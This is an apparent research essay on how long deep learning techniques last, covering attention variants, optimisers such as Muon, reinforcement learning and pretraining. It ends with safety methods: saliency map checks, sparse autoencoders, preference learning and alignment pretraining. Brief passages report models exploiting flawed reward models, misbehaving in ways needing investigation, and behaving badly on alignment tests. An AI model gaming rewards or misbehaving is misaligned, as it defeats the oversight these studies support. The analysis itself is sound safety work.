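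Some of these traits may be results of a technique's survival as well as reasons for it. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) argues that researchers can judge a method superior because of the benchmarks they happen to use. A fashionable method then attracts more tuning and follow-up work, which actually improves it. Backpropagation may lack a substitute partly because few people have spent years tuning alternatives.

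A forecaster can check in advance how hard other people are looking for a substitute for a technique and how much they would gain by finding one. They have good reason to look if the technique is slow, unstable or difficult to tune. A forecaster who checked this would have identified stacked RBMs, Hessian-free optimisation and GANs as vulnerable while they were still popular, but not SELU or dropout.

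### Should we expect current favourites to fall?

A forecaster could ignore the traits of individual techniques and argue from the record as a whole. According to a well-known argument of this kind in the philosophy of science, many past theories made successful predictions and were later abandoned as false, so today's successful theories will probably be abandoned too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* calls this the pessimistic induction. It is usually traced to Larry Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), which attacks the view that successful theories are at least approximately true.

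Applied to deep learning, the argument is that SwiGLU and RMSNorm will be replaced, because RBMs, sigmoid units and batch normalisation all worked well and were replaced anyway. The argument is in one way stronger here than in philosophy, because researchers can drop a technique that still works well, whereas a theory has to be false to be refuted.

The argument requires that researchers dropped most successful techniques. The record clearly shows that they dropped many, but we don't know how many there were in total. The table can't settle this because it deliberately includes both techniques that lasted and techniques that were dropped, so its seven failures out of 13 can't be used to estimate the true rate. A proper estimate would start with everything that textbooks recommended in some past year and track what happened to each item.

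Structural realists, who defend a modest form of realism, reply that part of a theory usually survives when the theory is replaced. Physicists gave up the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light waves, but kept Fresnel's equations for how light reflects. In his paper, Laudan disputes a related claim, that later theories preserve the relations in earlier theories and contain those theories as limiting cases.

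Some deep learning techniques remain in use as parts of later ones. Kingma and Ba showed that AdaGrad is a limiting case of Adam, with β₁ set to zero, β₂ approaching 1 and a suitably shrinking step size. Adam also retains momentum through m, its running average of gradients. Residual connections still add a block's input to its output, although designers have rearranged the layers inside the block. In *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, moving normalisation and the activation function ahead of the weights cut the error of a 164-layer network from 5.93% to 5.46%.

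This reply is probably right about deep learning, but it's much less useful for prediction than for history. Someone in 2010 who expected part of the RBM method to survive would have had to guess which part: learning from unlabelled data, training one layer at a time, energy functions or contrastive divergence. Only learning from unlabelled data became standard again, and the results of the time gave no clear reason to pick it over the others.

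### The Lindy rule

Another argument from the record uses only a technique's age. The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that have already lasted a long time to last longer still. In its simplest form, something that has lasted s years will last at least t more with probability

s / (s + t)

A two-year-old technique therefore has a 2/7, or 29%, chance of lasting another five years. The natural alternative is a constant hazard, where the risk of being dropped is the same at every age. If, for illustration, half of the remaining techniques are dropped every four years, the chance of lasting five more is 0.5^(5/4), or 42%.

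| Age of technique | Lindy rule, 5 more years | Lindy rule, 10 more years | Constant hazard, 5 more years | Constant hazard, 10 more years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 29% | 17% | 42% | 18% |
| 4 years | 44% | 29% | 42% | 18% |
| 12 years (Adam) | 71% | 55% | 42% | 18% |
| 62 years (momentum) | 93% | 86% | 42% | 18% |

Compared with a constant hazard with this half-life, the Lindy rule gives techniques younger than about three and a half years a lower chance of surviving another five years, and older ones a higher chance. The difference is largest for older techniques like momentum, for which the constant hazard gives an implausibly low chance of survival.

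*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that the Lindy rule can arise even when each item's hazard stays constant with age, as long as nobody knows what that hazard is. Suppose half of all new techniques are fragile, with a 50% chance of being dropped each year, and the other half are durable, with a 5% chance. An average new technique has a 72.5% chance of surviving its first year. After four years, most of the fragile ones have gone and 93% of the survivors are durable, so the average chance of surviving the next year has risen to 92%, even though no individual technique has become more robust.

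Ord's general version treats every hazard k between 0 and some maximum K as equally likely. Averaging the survival curves e^(−kt) gives

S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt)

When Kt is large, S(t) is close to 1/(Kt). The chance that a technique of age s lasts another t years is S(s + t)/S(s), or about s/(s + t). This approximation is rougher for young techniques. With K at 1 per year, a two-year-old technique has a 33% chance of lasting another five years, while the approximation gives 29%.

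The result depends on some techniques having almost no risk of being dropped. Ord notes that if every technique faces at least some fixed annual risk, the advantage of age eventually fades. Deep learning techniques may well face such a minimum risk, because a change of architecture can remove old and new ones together.

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, makes a more basic objection. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott had defended the same formula with the Copernican principle, the idea that you are probably not observing something at a special moment in its life. Caves shows that this argument works only while you don't know the thing's age. Once you know it, the prediction depends on what you already believed about how long such things last, and the formula is correct only if those beliefs include no typical time scale.

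To make the point, Caves listed six dogs over ten years old and offered Gott a $1,000 bet on each, at two to one in Gott's favour, that it would die before doubling its age. The formula gives each dog an even chance of reaching double its age, so under it Gott's expected winnings were $3,000. He declined. All six dogs died before doubling their ages, so Caves would have won every bet.

The lifespans of techniques are less predictable than those of dogs, but they do depend on some time scales, such as the two to three years it takes to develop a chip. A technique's age is also ambiguous. Adam dates from 2014, but the momentum it uses dates from 1964, so the rule gives Adam a 71% chance of lasting another five years and momentum a 93% chance. That difference is reasonable if one forecast is about Adam and the other is about momentum in general. The rule is most useful as a starting point when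 a forecaster knows little beyond a technique's age, mainly to correct for excitement about new techniques.

### Is turnover getting faster?

Both calculations assume that a year in 2026 is like a year in 2016, but data on language models suggest otherwise. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked how scientists used 62 models, based on more than 108,000 papers that cited them. A language model classified each citation by whether the paper used the cited model in its methods or only mentioned it.

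Use of a typical model rose, peaked and then fell. The peak came 4.0 years after release for models from 2019, 2.9 years for those from 2021 and 1.5 years for those from 2023. Across the 57 models with a clear peak, each later year of release was associated with a 27% shorter time to peak and a 23% shorter lifespan, which Trišović defined as the time that use stayed above half its maximum.

Some of this trend could come from the data ending in 2025, since a model released in 2023 could not yet have peaked four years after its release. When Trišović included only models with longer records, the trend weakened only modestly. Release year also predicted a model's lifespan much better than its size, architecture or openness did. This fits the pattern in the table, where whether a technique lasted depended more on its competitors than on its own qualities.

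But Trišović studied models and deliberately left out techniques, because scientists cite techniques without adopting them as tools. A model is a finished product that its developer usually plans to replace. Switching to the next one may take a user only a few minutes, while changing how a large network trains can put an expensive run at risk. All 62 models were also transformers, so the basic architecture stayed the same even as scientists replaced their models faster and faster. Attention and residual connections lasted through every generation.

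Data on techniques themselves suggest slower turnover. *From inference to prediction* (Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski, 2026) searched the titles and abstracts of scientific papers for 255 machine learning techniques and found 4.9 million papers that mentioned at least one. Convolutional networks grew quickly after 2015, levelled off, and began to lose share after 2021 as transformers spread. The decline came nine years after AlexNet and more than thirty years after researchers first trained convolutional networks with backpropagation.

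However, a falling share of mentions is weak evidence that a technique was abandoned. The total number of papers was growing fast, so a technique could lose share while more people used it each year. Authors also stop mentioning techniques that everyone takes for granted. Almost all deep networks are still trained with backpropagation, but few abstracts mention it.

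## Which capabilities techniques in use today look likely to last?

Developers of language models in late 2026 rely on attention, the AdamW optimiser, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and pretraining by next-token prediction. Attention and AdamW already have strong alternatives, and researchers disagree about how much further reinforcement learning and pretraining can improve models. Most of the public evidence comes from companies that release their models' weights, because the leading closed developers publish little about their methods.

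### Attention and the return of recurrence

Attention lets a model find a particular detail far back in a text, which LSTMs struggled to do. In full attention, the model compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the arithmetic. The model also stores a record of each earlier token in a key-value cache, which grows with the text. These computing and memory demands matter more now that AI agents work through hundreds of thousands of tokens.

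Linear attention cuts these costs by returning to the LSTM's approach of a memory with a fixed size. For each token, the model computes a key k (a label), a value v (the content to store) and a query q (what to look for). The simplest version keeps a matrix S:

new S = γ · old S + v kᵀ

output = new S · q

Here γ is slightly below 1, so old information fades. If γ is 0.99, a token's contribution falls to about 0.7% of its original size after 500 more tokens. Mamba-2, a state-space model, computes a different γ for each token. Gated DeltaNet also erases what S held under a key before storing something new there. As *Empowering Hybrid Attention Models on NPUs* (2026) explains, the amount of arithmetic now grows only in proportion to the length of the text, and the memory doesn't grow. But a matrix of fixed size can't keep every detail of a long text.

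Models that use only linear or recurrent layers have stayed small. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that models built on Mamba and two similar designs have fewer than 15 billion parameters. Hybrids, which mix these layers with attention, have done much better. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* classifies 101 models, of which 22 have linear or recurrent layers. All of those except xLSTM 7B, a descendant of the LSTM, also have attention. The list includes models as old as GPT-2 and does not measure how widely the models are used.

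The Chinese company MiniMax adopted a hybrid early. Its MiniMax-Text-01 model looked as good as full attention on the standard tests of the time, but Sun, the company's head of pretraining, recalls in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that at larger scale the hybrid had clear deficits in reasoning that links several facts. MiniMax therefore returned to full attention for a later model, M2.

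MiniMax also tested sliding-window attention, in which some layers attend only to the most recent tokens. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports almost no difference on a test of general knowledge (85.6 against 85.5 for full attention), but on one test with texts of 128,000 tokens, the score fell from 90 to 72. The comparison put sliding-window attention at a disadvantage because MiniMax converted a model that had started training with full attention. Sun found that such a model develops its retrieval patterns early and that later training can hardly change them.

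Another Chinese company, Moonshot, had more success. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reported that its hybrid outperformed full attention in matched comparisons. Moonshot then used the design in Kimi K3, released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, about 12 times as many as M2. K3 has 69 linear-attention layers and 24 full-attention layers. According to figures from SGLang, a project that develops software for running models, K3's cache takes 27 gigabytes for a million tokens, compared with 105 if every layer used full attention. MiniMax's bad experience is therefore stronger evidence against its own hybrid than against hybrids in general.

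A good explanation for why hybrids keep some full attention is that they rely on it to use distant text. In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small hybrids and then limited one kind of layer at a time to roughly the last 2,048 tokens. Limiting the full-attention layers made predictions on long texts much worse. Limiting the others made little difference, even for recurrent layers that could in principle retain information from the entire text. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) adds that the linear layers still help determine what the attention layers look for.

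The other main rival, sparse attention, keeps the lookup but applies it to fewer tokens. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a small extra component scores the earlier text and picks 16 blocks of 128 tokens, and the model attends only to those 2,048 tokens. In a 109-billion-parameter model, this performed about as well as full attention and cut the attention arithmetic per token by a factor of 28.4 at a length of one million tokens. The scoring still covers every earlier token, so the total arithmetic still grows with the square of the length, but it is much smaller than with full attention. DeepSeek-V4 uses sparse attention and also merges groups of tokens into single cache entries. At a million tokens, its larger version needs 27% of its predecessor's arithmetic per token and 10% of the cache, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

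Developers have started to combine linear and sparse attention. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes how K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November 2026, replaced K3's 24 full-attention layers with sparse ones. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* describes a similar mix, with 34 linear and 11 sparse layers.

The principle of attention, looking up earlier tokens by their content, will probably last, since every large open model uses it. The original implementation, in which every layer attends to every earlier token, is already becoming less common in models built for long texts.

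### AdamW and Muon

The optimizer AdamW rescales each weight's gradient separately, as Adam does, and also shrinks every weight slightly at each update. It was the unchallenged default for nearly a decade, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

Muon, introduced in 2024, works on a layer's whole matrix of weights. It takes the momentum matrix M, splits it into independent directions and makes them all the same size:

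M = UΣVᵀ, update = UVᵀ

U and Vᵀ contain the directions and Σ contains their sizes. Computing this exactly would be slow, so Muon repeatedly applies a formula that changes each size s to

as + bs³ + cs⁵

DeepSeek-V4's developers use a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315 for the first eight passes. A direction of size 0.1 grows to 0.34 after one pass and 0.99 after two. Sizes near 1 keep changing from pass to pass, so two final passes with other values of a, b and c stabilise them. Like Hessian-free optimisation, Muon is meant to make progress in directions that involve many weights at once, but it uses far less computation.

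Researchers disagree about how much Muon helps. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 carefully tuned optimisers on models with 0.1 billion to 1.2 billion parameters. Several inventors had claimed that their optimisers were twice as fast as AdamW. But changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW setup could also double its speed, so many of these claims came from comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best matrix-based optimisers were 1.4 times as fast at 0.1 billion parameters and only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. If the advantage kept shrinking by the same amount with each doubling of model size, it would disappear at about 3 billion parameters. By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues found that Adam's advantage over plain gradient descent seemed to stay constant with scale.

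Yet developers have adopted Muon for models hundreds of times larger than that. Moonshot used a modified Muon to train the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, with no sudden jumps in the loss, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 also use versions of Muon.

Batch size may explain part of the conflict. Large training runs use large batches to keep thousands of processors busy, and AdamW seems to perform less well with them. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that a 72-billion-parameter hybrid reached a lower loss with Muon than with AdamW, although Muon's batches were twice as large. Batch size also affects which newer optimiser looks best. Two others, AdEMAMix and MARS, performed best in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), and Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to the small batches in that study's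 most thoroughly tuned experiments.

Muon's other weakness is the time each update takes. In *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026), Muon had a lower loss than AdamW after the same number of steps at every size from 1.3 billion to 15 billion parameters, but AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less wall-clock time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) found the same pattern in small language models. It also found AdamW easier to tune, with an expected penalty for picking settings at random of 7.52%, versus 13.66% for Muon.

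A result from November 2026 is more worrying for Muon. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, pretrained nearly 600 small models and fine-tuned them on new tasks. Muon always gave a lower pretraining loss, but with enough pretraining data, the AdamW models learned new tasks better and forgot less. On a set of maths questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 training tokens per parameter in models with 30 million parameters, and at only 10 in models with 600 million. The larger version of DeepSeek-V4 was trained on about 21 tokens per parameter, or about 670 counting only the parameters active for each token. Nobody knows whether the pattern holds in models thousands of times larger, but developers who choose an optimiser by pretraining loss alone could miss it.

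Momentum combined with some rescaling of the gradient will very likely last, because AdamW and Muon both use it. AdamW has a good chance of surviving in a smaller role, as in DeepSeek-V4, which still uses it for the token embeddings, the output layer and the normalisation weights. Muon's position isn't secure, because it is only two years old and the Lindy rule gives it a 29% chance of lasting another five years. Two other matrix-based methods, Kron and Soap, also overtook it in Wen and colleagues' tests when training data were plentiful.

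### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Developers used to improve pretrained models mainly by training them on good answers, then rewarding answers that scored highly with a second model trained on people's preferences. The second model can make mistakes, and training tends to exploit them. For mathematics and programming, developers now rely more on rewards from a program that checks the answer. They still use preference training for tasks such as writing, where no program can check the answer.

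MiniMax trained M2 this way on code. The model gets a real bug to fix, and a program then checks that the tests that failed because of the bug now pass and that the tests that passed before still do. The tests don't always match the description of the bug, which can make the reward unreliable, so another model first checks that the two are consistent.

DeepSeek-V4's developers use a method called GRPO, in which the model makes several attempts at each problem. The method scores each attempt relative to the group:

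advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct and get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

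This has led to a dispute over whether the method adds abilities or only draws out existing ones. Sceptics point out that it can only reinforce answers the model already produces sometimes. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Training that raises its single-attempt success rate to 63% may therefore have made it more reliable without teaching it anything new.

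But improvements on individual steps multiply. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each right 10% of the time, it will solve the problem once in 100,000 attempts. The model can learn each step separately from easier problems. If this raises its success rate per step to 90%, it will solve the whole problem 59% of the time. One could still say that the model had the ability all along, but nobody could have used it. The difference between drawing out an ability and adding one therefore seems to be mostly one of degree.

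The dispute still matters for forecasting, because an ability that already exists might be reachable with less compute. The nearest substitute for reinforcement learning is distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, but it can only spread an ability that a teacher model already has. DeepSeek-V4's developers, for example, use reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then distil them all into one model.

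Training models on their own checked attempts will probably last, since it can take them beyond the examples people have written. GRPO, one algorithm for doing this, is much easier to replace. How widely developers can use the general approach depends on how many valuable tasks they can check reliably.

### Next-token pretraining

The best argument that next-token prediction will stay central is that reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. An untrained model choosing at random from M2's vocabulary of 200,064 tokens would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10^53 attempts. Pretraining also provides far more feedback. Every token in the text is a target, and M2 learned from 29.2 trillion of them, whereas a checked attempt may yield only a single reward.

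Critics of pretraining argue that the supply of good human text is limited and that imitating it is an indirect way to learn to act. When a model is trained to predict the next token, some of the training effort also goes into details that nobody could predict, such as which of two synonyms a writer chose. These are reasons to expect other kinds of training to grow, but they don't yet show that a model could do without pretraining.

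Recent changes have added to next-token prediction without replacing it. M2 and DeepSeek-V4 also learn to predict tokens further ahead. In a small version of M2, this raised the score on a mathematics test from 19.6 to 21.3 and left general knowledge unchanged. The extra predictions also speed up the finished model, which can draft several tokens and check them in a single pass. Next-token prediction may be spreading, too. *Kimi K3*, arxiviq's summary of that model's technical report, describes how Moonshot used it to train K3's image-processing network from scratch. Such networks are usually trained with contrastive methods such as SigLIP.

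Text diffusion, the nearest substitute for next-token prediction, would still learn from unlabelled text first, and that principle looks the most likely to last of any discussed here. Next-token prediction is also well placed to last, because it is simple, improves with more computation and has no rival of proven quality at the largest scale.

### What decline would look like

A forecaster can watch for different signs at each level:

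| Technique | Sign that the implementation is declining | Sign that the principle is declining |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Most new large models have no full-attention layers | A leading model with only recurrent layers matches others on long, multi-step tasks |
| AdamW | Developers stop using it even for embeddings and output layers | Plain gradient descent matches it in large runs |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | New model reports drop GRPO | Models trained only on examples match the best at mathematics and code |
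| Next-token pretraining | A leading language model uses text diffusion | A leading model starts with reinforcement learning and no pretraining |

Several of the signs in the middle column could plausibly appear by 2030. Those on the right look much less likely.

### Could AI-run research shorten the life of techniques?

If AI systems can run experiments cheaply, they may find substitutes for today's techniques sooner. If faster research raised a technique's yearly risk of becoming unnecessary from 10% to 20%, its chance of lasting ten years would fall from 35% to 11%.

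AI can already remove some of the obstacles to replacing established techniques. Sun chose full attention partly because the software for linear attention was immature. It lacked, for example, a good way to reuse stored results when two requests begin with the same text. Kimi (2026) has since built one for K3's linear layers, and reports that an early version of K3 did most of the team's GPU code optimisation late in the model's development. MiniMax's M2.7 diagnoses failed training runs. If such work comes to take much less effort, fewer ideas should be abandoned just because nobody wrote fast code for them.

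AI could also make tests easier to reproduce. Bansal and colleagues had two models implement the same 66 ideas, and 58 of the ideas gave nearly the same result with either model's code. Many techniques in earlier studies may have failed to transfer because they were reimplemented incorrectly, and this may become less of a problem.

But these experiments were too small to reveal the most important problems described above. The weaknesses of MiniMax's hybrid appeared only at larger scale, and Muon's disadvantage after fine-tuning appeared only with enough data. AI can write the code for a trillion-parameter test, but somebody still has to pay for the computation. Cheap experiments can also help the technique already in use, as when better tuning doubled AdamW's speed and removed much of its rivals' apparent lead. The evidence that AI speeds up this work comes mostly from developers describing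 their own models. It shows that AI does some of the work, but nobody has yet measured whether techniques are being replaced faster as a result.

The effect will probably be largest for parts that small experiments can test well, such as activation functions. Kimi K3 uses a newer function called SiTU, and DeepSeek-V4's developers have proposed replacing SwiGLU with something that needs less computation. Developers would still need a full-scale training run to show that a replacement for attention works.

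## Which safety techniques have been dropped or revised, and which might last?

Safety techniques are meant to make AI systems behave as people intend, or to help people find out when they don't. Most are less than ten years old, so few have been standard long enough to be abandoned. But researchers have already had to revise several, for different reasons from those that led them to keep or drop activation functions and optimisers.

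### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affected a network's answer. The simplest kind uses backpropagation to find how much the network's score for its answer would change if each pixel xᵢ changed slightly:

importance of pixel i = |∂(score) / ∂xᵢ|

Guided backpropagation, a popular variant, discards negative signals at every ReLU on the way back, which makes the maps much sharper.

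Nobody knows what a correct saliency map looks like, so people can mistakenly trust one because it looks sensible. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed replacing a network's trained weights with random ones and checking whether the map changes. It illustrated this with the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the gradient explanation is the pair of weights. If training gives weights of 3 and −1 and a random draw gives 0.2 and 0.5, the explanation has to change. A map that stays the same can't reflect what the network learned. A second test compares maps from a network trained on the correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels.

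According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the maps produced by guided backpropagation did not depend on the network's weights or training data, even though the method had performed well on other measures. An edge detector can also draw a convincing outline of a dog without any information about the network.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes the test depends on the images and the task, which makes the earlier result less conclusive than it looks. In its experiments, each image contained several objects, such as a digit and a shape, and different networks learned to name different ones. A good map should highlight the object that determines the label. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version of the test. The original result still shows that guided backpropagation can produce a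 plausible map from an untrained network, but it doesn't show that the method's maps of trained networks are useless.

The randomisation test has lasted better than the method that failed it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a new kind of saliency map, randomising the network one layer at a time. The maps produced after randomisation had low similarity to the originals, which the paper took as evidence that the original maps reflect what the model uses.

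### Sparse autoencoders

Single units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has units, by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover those directions. It takes a list of activations x from inside the model, turns it into a longer list of features z, and rebuilds x from them:

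z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

rebuilt x = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖x − rebuilt x‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

Each column of W_dec is a direction, and zⱼ is the strength of feature j. The last term is a penalty that keeps most features at zero. Suppose x is (3, 4) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild x exactly as 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, with a total strength of 7, or as 5 times the third, with a total strength of 5. Using the third direction alone gives a lower penalty and needs only one feature.

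Like sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the Google network that learned to recognise cats in 2012 combined a reconstruction error with a penalty on active features. Interpretability researchers revived this approach to explain networks after vision researchers had stopped using it for pretraining. They used early SAEs to find features for DNA sequences and legal terms. Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and used it to make a chatbot that mentioned the bridge in every answer.

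In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs helped with a practical task, detecting harmful requests. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources, some of them disguised in ways the detectors had not seen. The rival method was a linear probe, which predicts directly from the activations:

P(harmful) = σ(w · x + b)

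The probe was almost perfect, even on the new prompts. A detector that used one SAE feature could not fit even the training data. One that used about 20 features did well on prompts like those in training but clearly worse on the new ones. Extra training on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructed activations also did worse than one trained on the originals, which suggests that the SAE had lost relevant information.

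Smith and colleagues had hoped for the opposite, because a detector limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns. The SAE features did help them quickly spot formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as whether a prompt ended in brackets, and they removed those differences.

DeepMind's team then lowered the priority of SAE research. They wrote that this experiment alone would not have been enough reason to do so, but other groups had similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simple methods did about as well as SAEs even at tasks where SAEs had first looked promising, such as spotting accidental patterns in data. The team kept SAEs as a tool for exploring data, and wrote that it is "extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues". A forecaster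 would have had the same difficulty in 2006 with plain deep networks, which looked fundamentally flawed but mostly needed better starting weights.

### What the defenders say

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment did not test the main claims made for SAEs. Marks said that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might lose to a linear probe, because the experiment tests whether detectors generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. Marks also argued that when a simple probe does a task well, this shows that the task didn't need interpretability, not that SAEs are a poor interpretability method. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap still suggested SAEs had failed to find the right concept, and asked why good uses for SAEs were so hard to find if they were a big advance.

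In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) offered a way to reconcile the findings. The negative results came from tasks where researchers already knew which concept they wanted. One group ran 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Another tried to detect 500 concepts or make a model write about them, and asking the model to include the concept worked better than using an SAE. A method trained for a known concept has an advantage on such tasks, and an SAE's rebuilt activations contain less information than the originals. But a linear probe can't list concepts nobody thought to look for. SAEs have had more success at finding these, for instance in suggesting what makes people click on a news headline.

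Peng and colleagues' distinction fits DeepMind's experience, where SAEs did worse than other methods at detecting harm but revealed the formatting problem. However, they drew it after seeing the results, and Kantamneni and colleagues had already used simpler methods to match SAEs at one kind of discovery. The distinction would be more convincing if SAEs later revealed important things that simpler methods missed.

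Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, raised a more basic doubt with a test much like the one for saliency maps. They trained SAEs with some parts fixed at random values or held close to them, and compared these with fully trained ones:

| Measure (higher is better) | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
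| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These scores are therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the model's real concepts. The results count more strongly against the measures than against SAEs, because the "partly random" SAEs could still learn a lot. In the mildest version, each direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which still allows a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to the start. In the other versions, the rest of the SAE trained normally.

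Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variation. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. When all the directions were equally common, the fourth design recovered 99.9% of them, while one of the others found 3 of the 3,200. At least part of the failure therefore comes from the design, though none of the four did well in the realistic case.

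### From full explanations to nearer goals

DeepMind's team went further in December 2025, when *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described its move from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to problems where experiments could show whether the team was making progress. Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team's main long-term aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing how models think at other levels of detail.

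Lindsey mostly cites new needs. Models have misbehaved in ways that need investigating, and the team worries that reading models' written reasoning will become a less reliable way to catch problems. So the change is only weak evidence that a full explanation of a model is impossible. It shows that a long-term research programme can lose priority because something else became urgent, which nobody could have predicted by testing its methods.

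Researchers still use the principle behind SAEs, which is to learn about activations without labels. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that explains activations in ordinary language. Kantamneni, one of the method's lead developers, had earlier led some of the most thorough negative tests of SAEs. Work on SAEs also continues. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) reports that an SAE can work well even if its features are not reproducible.

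### Human feedback: the algorithm changed

Learning from human feedback has been far more durable. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model r learns to predict their choices:

P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. The language model then learns to produce answers with a high value of

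r(answer) − β · log[π(answer) / π₀(answer)]

where π is the probability under the model in training and π₀ the probability under the model it started from. The second part discourages the model from drifting too far in pursuit of reward. OpenAI used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the model's probabilities, for its InstructGPT models of 2022. PPO works but is awkward, because it usually keeps several large networks in memory at once.

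In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. They showed that the best possible model under the formula above implies its own reward, β · log(π/π₀) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Putting this into the equation for preferences gives a loss that can train the language model directly on pairs in which people preferred A:

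loss = −log σ(β · log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β · log[π(B)/π₀(B)])

At the start of training, the loss is 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, the loss falls to 0.626.

Meta used DPO for Llama 3. Other developers use GRPO, which can work with a learned reward model or a program that checks answers. The source of the feedback has changed too. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model judges answers using human-written principles.

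A forecaster in 2022 would therefore have been right to expect learning from preferences to last, but not to expect PPO to remain the only serious way of doing it. Preference learning survived for reasons that have little to do with safety. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that RLHF has a moderate cost, can be added to other training, and makes a raw pretrained model much more usable. Companies would want it even if they had no interest in preventing catastrophes. Its popularity is little evidence of how well it would work on systems whose answers people can't judge.

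### Putting preferences into pretraining

Developers normally pretrain a model on whatever text is useful and correct its behaviour afterwards. In 2023 Tomasz Korbak and colleagues tried to do both at once. Their most successful method scored each piece of pretraining text and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model still learned from all the text, and users could ask for the good kind by starting their prompt with the good marker. In small models this cut unwanted output, such as offensive text, by up to a factor of ten. It also worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by correction.

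Few researchers followed this up for the next two years. Researchers seem to have abandoned the idea without refuting it, and cost is a likely reason. A researcher can try a new kind of fine-tuning on an existing model, but testing a change to pretraining means training a new model.

A second group returned to the idea in April 2025. In January 2026 a team from Geodesic Research, Cambridge, Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute published the strongest results so far, calling the method alignment pretraining. They trained models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and changed how the training text described AI systems. Models trained on ordinary text behaved badly on 45% of the team's tests. That fell to 31% when the team filtered out descriptions of AI behaving badly, and to 9% when they added many descriptions of AI behaving well.

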